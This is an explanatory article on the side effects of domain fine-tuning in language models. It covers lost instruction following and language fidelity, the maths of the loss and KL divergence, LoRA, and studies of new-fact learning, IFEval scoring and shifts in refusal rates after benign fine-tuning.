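# Side effects of fine-tuning: how training a language model on one domain can damage its instruction following and fluency

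## Supervised fine-tuning and the terms needed to judge it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the most widely used kind, a developer collects prompts and the desired answers, then trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The aim is usually to make a general model better at one subject or task, called the target domain, such as tax law or radiology reports. This often works, but it also often weakens abilities the developer didn't intend to change, such as following instructions or writing correct sentences in the user's language.

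Suppose a company that makes water pumps downloads a general-purpose assistant and trains it on 5,000 questions and short answers from its English service manuals. A mechanic in Hamburg then asks, in German, which grease the main bearing takes, and wants the reason in one sentence. Before the training, the model answered in one fluent German sentence but named the wrong grease. Now it correctly names lithium grease, but it answers in English and leaves out the reason. When the mechanic asks again for German, the model gets the articles and case endings wrong.

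A test of the model's pump facts would show only improvement. Judging such a model requires distinguishing knowledge, instruction following and fluency. Knowledge is whether the facts in the answer are right. Instruction following is whether the answer meets the explicit requirements of the request, such as its format, length, wording or language. Fluency is whether a native reader finds the writing grammatical and natural, even if it is false. Language fidelity, which means replying in the language the user wrote in or asked for, also needs a separate measure, because a model can write flawless English to someone who asked in German.

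This happens in real models. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate nutrients from English descriptions of meals. The estimates improved, but the models largely stopped replying to other users in their own languages, and one answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

### How a raw model becomes an assistant

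A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To produce a reply, a program picks the next token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anything a model gains or loses in training comes from changes to these weights.

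The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of web pages, books and code. A pretrained model can continue a text, but that is a different skill from answering a question. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook *The RLHF Book*, gives an example. Asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because the text could plausibly be a list of questions. Developers fix this with SFT on many instructions and responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The habits that make a model useful as an assistant therefore come from these later stages, and SFT uses far less text than pretraining.

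### Why people fine-tune, and what they start from

Outsiders cannot do any of this without the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further, although the licence may set conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen family among those with a licence that lets users modify the model and sell the result. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own count of more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main site for sharing such models, counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. The number depends on what counts as a derivative, but by any of these counts, adapting open-weight models is common.

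People fine-tune models mostly for practical reasons. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from an AI company that sells a fine-tuning service, points out that a small model with strong training often beats a larger general one in its field. The small model also costs less to run, and it can run on the owner's machines, which matters when the data are private. Training can also give a model knowledge that public models of any size lack, such as the contents of a company's internal documents.

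Developers then have to choose between the raw model and the finished assistant, since most families offer both. Many take the assistant. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how models descend from one another, mapped 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family and found more links to the assistant version than to any other. One family is weak evidence about the whole field, but developers also have a practical reason to start from the assistant, because good assistant training takes data and scoring models that most companies don't have. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) gives this reason for starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and its model still gained more than 15 percentage points in the new domain. Starting from the assistant doesn't seem to lower final quality much either. *Intern-S1* (2025), the report on a scientific model, describes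 small-scale comparisons in which the assistant did as well as the raw model or slightly better.

The parent model is the model before fine-tuning. If the parent is already an assistant, it can also lose its ability to follow instructions, which a model that has only been pretrained lacks.

### The loss, with numbers

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the model is. For SFT that number, the loss, is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. For a prompt x and an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T:

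L = −(1/T) × [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ]

Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token of the given answer after the prompt and the answer's first token, even if the model would have written a different first token. The prompt's tokens normally don't count toward the loss, because the model should learn to answer questions and doesn't need to predict them.

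Suppose one of the pump company's answers is "lithium grease" and it splits into three tokens: "lithium", "grease", and a marker that ends the reply. The probabilities below are made up.

| Token | Probability before training | Negative log | Probability after some training | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lithium" | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| "grease" | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
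| end of reply | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.073 | | 0.511 |

A loss of 1.073 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.34 per token, and a loss of 0.511 to about 0.60. These are geometric means, so 0.34 is the cube root of 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50. The token "lithium" accounts for more than two thirds of the starting loss. The training signal is therefore strongest for the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and very weak for those it would have written anyway.

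The company wanted to teach a fact about grease, but as the third row shows, the loss also falls when the model becomes more likely to stop after two words. The textbook chapter *Supervised Fine-Tuning* (No Starch Press, 2026) warns that the model learns whatever behaviour the examples contain, intended or not.

The bigger problem is what the examples leave out. Every term in the formula is the probability of a token in a training answer, so no term covers a question in German, a request for one sentence, or anything else outside those 5,000 pairs. If two models predict the English answers equally well, they get the same loss, even if one has lost all its German. Training can damage the model's German because the weights it changes to predict the English answers also produce the German. The loss doesn't measure this damage, so a developer who watches only the loss curve will see a healthy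 run whether or not it occurs.

The problem is older than language models. McCloskey and Cohen called it "catastrophic interference" in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (1989), and it later became known as "catastrophic forgetting". In one of their experiments, retold in French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), a small neural network learned the sums that involve adding one and then trained on those that involve adding two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the second, and to zero by the fifteenth. Researchers now use "forgetting" more loosely for any measured drop, after training, in something the parent model could do, whether the ability is gone or merely unused.

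### How far the weights move, and which ones

After each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. It then moves each weight in the direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the move. Lambert's *Course Prereqs* gives the basic rule, in which the new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient. With a weight of 0.5, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.00001, the new weight is 0.49998. In practice, optimisers rescale the gradient separately for each weight, but the learning rate plays the same role.

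Fine-tuning normally uses a much lower learning rate than pretraining. According to the RLHF Book, the research model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, a thirtieth of that. Its successor, Olmo 3, used five to eight times that SFT rate, partly because it packed more text into each training step, so the right rate depends on the set-up. If the rate is too low, the model hardly learns the domain, and if it is too high, the model starts losing general abilities.

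An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. If the pump company trains in batches of 50 pairs, an epoch is 100 updates, and three epochs train the model on every answer three times.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the popular alternative that needs less memory and compute. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A model stores most of its weights in large grids called matrices. To an original matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), so the model computes with W₀ + BA. The rank, r, can be very small.

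A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size used in OpenAI's GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while A and B at rank 4 together hold only 98,304. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 this way, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the parent model, and subtracting BA later restores the parent.

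Leaving the parent's weights unchanged doesn't guarantee that the fine-tuned model keeps the parent's abilities. The model that answers the mechanic runs on the sum W₀ + BA, and the low rank of BA restricts the form of the change but not its size. Only experiments can show how much protection LoRA gives in practice.

### Where the training text comes from

The pump company could train on the manuals themselves instead of on questions and answers. This is called document training, continued pretraining or mid-training. The loss has the same form as before, but it includes every token of the manual because there is no prompt to leave out. Document training suits knowledge that exists only as running text, but the data contains no examples of anyone answering a request. When Thinking Machines trained the assistant Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its knowledge of the documents improved,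 but it got worse at following instructions.

Training text is on-policy if it was sampled from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action, here the next token). Text from any other source is off-policy, including answers by the company's engineers, the manuals, and the output of a bigger model. Distillation means training one model to match the outputs or probabilities of another, and it can use either kind of text.

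*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the losses for SFT and reinforcement learning. One of the two main differences is the source of the answers. SFT uses a fixed outside collection, while reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself and weights each by its score, which can mean lowering a bad answer's probability. An engineer's answer may contain wording that the model would almost never produce, like "lithium" in the table above, and training on such tokens strongly affects the model's parameters. The model's own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability.

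In the strict sense of "on-policy", as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* explains, samples must come from the model in its exact current state. Many people who work on language models also use the term for samples from an earlier version, such as the parent model just before fine-tuning began. A fixed set of the model's own answers stops meeting the strict definition after the first update, because the weights have changed, and it gradually becomes more off-policy as training continues.

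### KL divergence

To say how far a fine-tuned model has moved from its parent, researchers usually compare the probabilities that the two give to the same outputs. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum over all outcomes i of P(i) × log( P(i) / Q(i) )

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Take the mechanic's German question and reduce the reply to two outcomes, German or English. Say the parent, P, replies in German with probability 0.99 and in English with 0.01, while the fine-tuned model, Q, does each with probability 0.5. With natural logarithms:

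KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.64

KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.61

The KL divergence between the same two models is 0.64 in one direction and 1.61 in the other. The first figure averages over the parent's replies, which are almost never in English, so an English reply, the outcome on which the two models disagree most, gets a weight of only 0.01. The second averages over the other model's replies and gives that outcome a weight of one half. Lambert concedes that people who train models often use "KL distance" to mean how much a model has changed, but a distance would be the same in both directions, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without its direction.

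For whole replies, the sum has far too many terms to compute, so researchers estimate it by sampling replies from the first model and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each reply. The result also depends on the prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues put the parent first and average over prompts from the new task, so they can measure drift without testing the old abilities.

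SFT reduces a different KL divergence, the one from the training answers to the model. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that the SFT loss equals this divergence plus a constant. This divergence does not depend on the parent. Many different models could give good answers about pumps, some close to the parent and others far from it, and which one SFT produces depends on whose answers it copies.

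## What a gain on knowledge questions consists of

A higher score on knowledge questions after fine-tuning can come from new facts, from easier access to old ones, or from learning the form of answer that the test expects. For example, the pump company's model may name the right grease because it learned that fact during fine-tuning. Or the parent model may already have learned it from a manual in its pretraining text, but failed to produce it when the mechanic asked. On other questions, the parent may have known the answer but lost the mark because it wrote three paragraphs where the answer key has two words.

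Much of a gain on knowledge questions can come from easier access to facts the model already held. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model held a fact, they gave it the passage up to just before the answer and checked whether it could finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. Then they asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The strongest models held 95 to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25 to 33% unless they reasoned first. Smaller models held fewer. A company's own data should contain more that is new to a model, because a pump maker's service manual, for example, is much less likely than Wikipedia to be in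 the pretraining text.

### A test that separates them

The test starts before any training. The developer asks the parent every question many times, first plain and then with a few worked examples of other questions and answers in the prompt. The examples show the expected form without giving away the fact. The developer sorts the questions by whether the parent gets them right always, sometimes or never, and keeps part of each group out of the training data. After training, each kind of gain appears in a different place:

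| Where the score rises | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The parent itself, once the prompt contains worked examples | Form of answer, since no weight has changed |
| Questions kept out of training that the parent sometimes got right | Easier access |
| Questions from the training data that the parent never got right, now in new wording | New facts |

Suppose the parent answers 30 of 100 pump questions correctly when asked plainly and 45 when given worked examples, and the fine-tuned model answers 70. Worked examples alone can produce 15 of the 40 extra points, without training. If 10 of the other 25 points come from questions the parent sometimes got right, and 15 from questions it never got right, the gain is roughly 15 points of form, 10 of access and 15 of new facts.

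Two weaknesses remain. First, "never" only means never in the attempts made, so with too few attempts, facts the parent already knew will look new. Second, worked examples may not teach the parent the whole form, so the developer should also train a second copy of the parent on questions of the same form about other subjects. Any improvement that copy shows on pump questions doesn't come from learning about pumps.

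### The 2024 finding on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues introduced this kind of sorting in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They tested one Google model, PaLM 2-S, on short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They asked each question using ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. For 36% of the questions, none of the 170 answers was correct, and they labelled these questions unknown.

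Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its score on fresh questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Further training taught it the rest but made it worse at other questions. When the set contained only unknown facts, the model's score on fresh questions that the parent had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at its best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. They call such errors hallucinations, though the word usually covers any fluent false statement.

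A simple formula fitted their results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half of the set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, the predicted score falls to 36.4%.

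The same experiments provide good evidence that fine-tuning can make facts a model already has easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the same parent model on two training sets of the same size and format. The first set contained facts that the parent always got right, and the second contained facts that it got right only with some prompts. On new questions of the second kind, the model trained on the first set scored 60.1% and the model trained on the second scored 69.9%. Neither had seen the answers in fine-tuning, and both had learned the same format, so the difference must lie in how well they recalled facts they already had. On new questions that the parent never got right, no version scored above 3.2%. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use facts it already has, although they tested only one parent model.

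### More examples, worse answers

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory without documents to consult. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples scored up to 14 percentage points lower than models fine-tuned on 240.

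To sort the examples, they turned each fact into a sentence for the parent to complete. They wrote 21 templates for each topic and sampled each prompt ten times. Facts that the parent never completed correctly went into group 0. The others went into groups 1 to 4, according to whether the parent succeeded in up to a quarter of attempts, up to half, up to three quarters, or more.

The 14-point figure compares 1,920 examples from group 0 with 240 from group 2, so both the amount of data and its familiarity differ. Within group 0, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score by 8.9 points. Ye and colleagues write that 240 examples were best for every group, but in the runs they used for their next experiment, group 4 did slightly better with 1,920 (55.2% against 54.0%). More data did serious damage when the facts were unfamiliar to the parent model, and much less or none when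 it knew them well.

After training on 1,920 examples from group 0, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 16.1% of the fresh questions that the parent had got right in up to a quarter of attempts, compared with 36.6% after training on the same number from group 2. Both versions stayed below 2% on facts that the parent had never completed. As in Gekhman and colleagues' work, training on unfamiliar facts didn't make the model better at other unfamiliar facts, and it made the model worse at facts it had previously recalled only some of the time.

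Ye and colleagues then undid part of the training. They ranked the weights by how much fine-tuning had changed them and set the most changed ones back to the parent's values. Less than 1% of the weights accounted for over 70% of the total change. Restoring 20% of the weights reversed more than 90% of the change and raised the score of every 8B model that had trained on 1,920 examples. The group 0 model went from 45.0% to 54.8%, close to the 55.3% it had scored with 240 examples. Accuracy on the training questions also improved. So most of the change in the weights had added no knowledge, and at least some of the facts that seemed lost were still recoverable. But with 40% of the weights restored, two of the five models collapsed, and with 60% restored, all of them scored below 2%.

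### What later work confirmed and corrected

The main finding has held up on other models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on two Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested on held-out known facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy did not fall like this, which shows that the unknown facts cause the damage, rather than fine-tuning on questions and answers by itself.

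Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model a general habit of answering without grounds, but an experiment with invented places points to a different explanation. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which country each place belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. A general habit should form equally well with names or codes. But the model's score on real places it had known fell 39 points after it learned a million realistic names, and at most 4 points after it learned as many codes. At least in this artificial setting, the damage depends mostly on how closely the new names resemble those the model already knew.

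The straight-line formula also looks too simple. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth. They taught a model about some of these people beforehand so they could control which facts were new. When every fact about one attribute was new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even though the other three attributes contained only known facts. With the same share of new facts, accuracy fell much less when the affected attribute kept some known ones. This may help explain why Ye and colleagues' group 0, which contained nothing familiar, did so badly.

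These experiments all use short factual questions, which are easy to control but unlike most training data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took real conversations written by volunteers and varied the share of factual claims in the answers that the parent model, Qwen3-4B-Base, already knew. The fine-tuned models then wrote short biographies of 500 people. When all the claims in training were known, 51.8% of the biographical claims were correct, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Almost the entire drop occurs between all and half, so the relationship is again not linear.

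Part of that improvement comes from declining to answer, because the percentage counts only the biographies that the models wrote. If a model skips obscure people, its remaining answers will look better. The model trained on only known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the half-known version. It also made fewer correct claims in total (2,679 compared with 4,268), so a company that wants its model to answer more questions might not call this a gain.

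### Facts about Sweden

Document training should be better suited to adding facts, since it can cover far more text. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) describes a test of 1,293 questions about Swedish public figures and sports events, each in Swedish and English. Kunz compared the assistant version of Llama-3-8B with a version that the research centre AI Sweden had trained further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text.

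The further-trained model correctly answered 134 Swedish questions that the original had missed, but missed 92 that the original had got right. Both answered 165 correctly. The net gain is 42 questions, or 3.2 percentage points, despite the loss of more than a third of what the original could answer. The gains were mostly about people little known abroad, such as television presenters. The losses were stranger; for example, after training on additional Swedish text, the model could no longer identify the park Slottskogen as the start of the Gothenburg half marathon.

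Some of the 134 facts may not have been new. Each model answered each question once, so if it recalls a fact only with some wordings, it could get the question right or wrong by chance. Better Swedish could also have helped the model recall Swedish facts it already held. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied about 80 models in 13 languages, not including Swedish. After correcting for each model's general command of the language, it found that models nearly always did better on questions about local culture in the local language than in English.

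The further-trained model scored 13.0% on the English questions, against the original's 21.2%, but it answered them in Swedish because its instruction tuning had used only Swedish. The scoring program looked for the words of the English answer in the reply. If the answer was "drums", a correct reply in Swedish got no credit, while a name like Husqvarna would match because it is the same in both languages. The low score reflects the model's failure to reply in English and can't show how many facts it lost.

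### Better answers that give way more easily

A real gain in knowledge can also fail when the user says something false. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 everyday scenarios from descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the right advice is for the host to set it aside and open it later. They fine-tuned three models on model answers for 67 of the countries, using prompts that named the country but not the norm. Two other language models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm.

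| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, countries seen in training | 58.6 → 70.4% | 63.9 → 73.9% | 73.7 → 78.2% |
| Correct advice, countries not seen | 60.2 → 67.0% | 62.5 → 70.5% | 73.7 → 77.3% |
| Correct advice despite a false norm in the prompt, seen countries | 17.3 → 5.7% | 16.8 → 4.0% | 40.8 → 15.3% |

The models gained 4.5 to 11.8 points on countries in the training data. On eight countries that the training data left out (second row), they still gained 3.6 to 8.0 points, roughly 60 to 80% as much. Some new facts may have carried over, since neighbouring countries share customs. But a good part of the improvement probably came from easier access to norms the models already held, or from practice in giving the kind of advice that the judges accept.

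The third row shows where the models got worse. When the prompt stated that people in Indonesia open gifts at once, the fine-tuned models went along with it even more often than before. Arif and colleagues attribute this to SFT teaching the models to follow whatever the prompt states. That is plausible, but the training prompts stated no norms, so the experiment doesn't show why this habit grew. The habit does respond to training. When the data also included prompts with true and false norms, and answers that corrected the false ones, the models gave the right advice in 85 to 92% of the false-norm cases and kept most of their gain. But they followed true norms for these countries 5 to 6 points less often than before any fine-tuning.

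### When only the form has changed

A gain on knowledge questions is hardest to judge when the model has learned no new facts. Kaplan and colleagues came close to producing such a gain by training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. The resulting model learned how to answer questions but picked up almost no new facts. It correctly answered 94.6% of the training questions whose answers were already stored in the parent model, and 1% of the rest.

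A developer could easily mistake such a model for a better-informed one. New test questions won't reveal the mistake if they have the same form as the training questions, because the model has learned that form. The problem isn't rare. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of language model tests, puts the share that require a specific output format at 21.1% and recommends testing the ability to produce the required format separately.

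Putting worked examples in the parent's prompt helps separate gains in knowledge from gains in handling the answer format, but perhaps not completely. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares having a model answer multiple-choice questions with a letter to having it score the full text of each option. On some tasks, models did far worse with letters, and even ten worked examples often failed to close the gap. If the parent still has trouble with the format after ten examples, its score will understate what it knows, and the fine-tuned model's improvement at the format will look like a gain in knowledge.

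If a model scores lower when the form of the questions changes after training, it may still have learned the facts. Calderon and colleagues found that models often can't recall a fact they have learned when the question is reversed. A model that had learned which grease the bearing takes might still fail when asked which bearing takes lithium grease.

Varying the training gives clearer evidence. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write step-by-step instructions, describes two such checks. The first applies the same fine-tuning to earlier and later checkpoints from the parent model's pretraining. If the gain were mostly in form, an earlier checkpoint should gain about as much as a later one. The second restricts training to certain topics, because a gain in form should spread equally to all topics. In that study, neither check supported form as the full explanation.

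In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) trained four models on several kinds of Arabic text. Training on poetry raised scores on idioms by 2.3 points on average, while a control run on questions about Arabic language and grammar lowered them by 2.4, so exposure to Arabic alone doesn't explain the gain from poetry. On a test of Arab culture, however, training on cultural material barely helped, while the control run raised the scores of all four models, by 2.4 points on average. That is only about four more correct answers on a 180-question test, and the grammar questions include some incidental cultural content. Still, without the control run, a developer who trained on cultural material and saw a 2-point rise would probably have attributed it to the cultural content.

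## How instruction following is lost

A model fine-tuned on machine maintenance can learn the right grease for every bearing and still ignore a request to answer in one sentence. Researchers often measure this kind of failure with IFEval, a test from Google. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test, which uses only requirements that a program can check. It can include a request for 450 to 500 words but not one for a funny tone, because readers disagree about what is funny. The test has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of 25 kinds of requirement.

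### How IFEval scores a reply

The first two checks below follow the public code of *MathIF*, a 2025 test for mathematics problems that builds on Google's program.

| Requirement in the prompt | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Exactly three bullet points | Whether exactly three lines begin with a single asterisk or a hyphen |
| The whole answer in Chinese | Whether a language-detection program labels the answer as Chinese |
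| A particular closing sentence | Whether the reply ends with that sentence |

Such checks are fast and repeatable but very literal. If a line in a maths answer reads "-13x + 3", the program counts it as a bullet point because it begins with a minus sign. If the reply is only a number, the language detector can't identify a language, and the program counts the language requirement as met.

IFEval can score replies strictly or loosely. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the reply fails because the asterisks that mark bold text break the match, although most people would accept it. Loose scoring also checks edited copies of the reply, made by removing the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination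 of these. The reply passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, meets the requirement.

Loose scoring makes the opposite mistake of passing some replies that break the instruction. For example, a 60-word reply to a request for at most 50 words fails under strict scoring. Loose scoring also checks the reply without its first line, so if that line has 15 words, the remaining 45 are within the limit and the reply passes.

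Scores also depend on whether they count prompts or requirements. An example prompt in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the test in a UK government collection, asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with at least 300 words, at least three highlighted sections and no commas. If a model writes 350 words with three highlighted sections and one comma, it gets two out of three on the instruction-level score but fails the prompt on the prompt-level score. In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the requirements but fully satisfied only 76.9% of the prompts, both under strict scoring. Inspect Evals averages the strict and loose versions of both scores into one figure, so IFEval scores from different reports aren't always comparable.

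IFEval is also narrow. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes two broader tests, IFBench and FollowBench. IFBench is harder and has 58 kinds of requirement that a program can check. FollowBench includes requirements about style and situation, which another language model has to judge. The fine-tuning studies below use IFEval or similar tests, so their results cover format, length and wording much better than tone.

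### Skill, helpfulness and refusal are separate

A model can solve a problem and ignore the user's requirements, or meet the requirements and get the problem wrong. MathIF measures the two separately. For this test, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, took 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to international competitions, and added one, two or three checkable requirements to each. They mark the final answer without regard to the requirements. For the requirements, let sᵢ be 1 if the reply meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't:

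hard accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

soft accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Fu and colleagues tested 23 models built for mathematical reasoning, most of which write out long reasoning before they answer. The best of them, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement on only 50.7% of the problems, a measure called hard accuracy. Soft accuracy gives partial credit, so a reply that meets two of three requirements has a soft accuracy of 0.67 and a hard accuracy of 0.

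Fu and colleagues see a trade-off between solving problems correctly and following instructions. Their better evidence is an experiment that repeated the requirements just before the final answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy (the share of replies that met every requirement) rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. They also found that, in four models, replies that were correct and followed the instructions were rarer than replies that did only one of the two. This can happen without any trade-off. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the four, was correct on 32.1% of the problems and followed the instructions on 27.9%. If the two were independent, about 9% of its replies would do both (0.321 × 0.279), 23% would only be correct and 19% would only follow the instructions.

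Passing these checks doesn't mean a reply is helpful. None of the checks for the Raymond III prompt test whether the summary is about Raymond. Three hundred words of nonsense would pass if they included three highlighted sections and no commas, while an excellent summary with one comma would fail. Developers need other tests to measure helpfulness.

Refusing harmful requests can conflict with following instructions. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions in exactly three bullet points, a model that rightly declines has not followed the instruction. Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses, even when the training data is harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models with LoRA on 1,000 harmless prompts and answers, in English or in one of eight other languages. They then sent each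 model 440 harmful requests and counted how often it complied.

Training raised compliance in one model and lowered it in another. Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the English requests before training, 65.5% after training on the English data and 76.8% after training on the Hindi version. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after training on the English data and to 36.5% after the Hindi version. This drop may not be an improvement, because the model also became less willing to answer harmless prompts, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down.

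The effect also depended on the language of the test. After training on the Portuguese data, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training in languages other than English mostly lowered its compliance with harmful requests in English. Across the six models, these changes had no consistent relationship with scores on a short test of general knowledge, so a developer can't infer from a stable knowledge score that a model still refuses what it used to refuse. Hawkins and colleagues didn't compare the changes in compliance with IFEval scores, so it remains open whether refusals and instruction following tend to change together. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

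### Training on company documents

Thinking Machines measured what Qwen3-8B gained and lost from training on internal documents, using questions about the company and IFEval.

| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |

Training on documents alone raised the model's company knowledge by 25 points and lowered its instruction following, measured by IFEval, by 40 points. With 30% chat in the mix, knowledge rose by 18 points and instruction following fell by 6. Most companies would probably accept gaining 7 fewer points of knowledge to avoid losing 34 points on IFEval.

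Thinking Machines made the chat data by having the model itself, Qwen3-8B, answer prompts from Tulu 3, a broad collection of chat and instruction data. Developers often protect old abilities by replay, which means mixing in some of the model's earlier training data, but Thinking Machines had no access to Qwen3's pretraining text. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat abilities less well than Qwen3-8B's own.

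To find the best proportion of chat to document text, Thinking Machines trained separate models on different mixes. Models trained on a larger share of document text gained more knowledge. With at least 30% chat, the models kept most of their instruction following, but no mix kept the full IFEval score of 85%. Even training on chat alone lowered the score, even though the chat data consisted of the model's own answers. With every mix, the score fell as training went on. When the learning rate decreased steadily towards zero, the score levelled off and then partly recovered.

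Thinking Machines also tried LoRA, hoping that restricting changes to the weights would do less harm. The LoRA version learned less about the company and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

This experiment used document training, so it can't show how much instruction following the pump company's model would lose from training on 5,000 questions and answers. The documents and test questions are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. Thinking Machines also had some interest in showing a large loss, because the same report presents a remedy, on-policy distillation.

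### Training on questions and answers alone

Training only on questions and answers can do even more damage. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small assistants separately on two subjects, using 9,600 questions with short answers for each subject. The questions came from new biomedical articles or from documents on energy and engineering. After the biomedical training, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 points, but its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%. Across the six combinations of model and subject, IFEval scores fell by an average of 44.9 points, and the smallest fall was 33.3.

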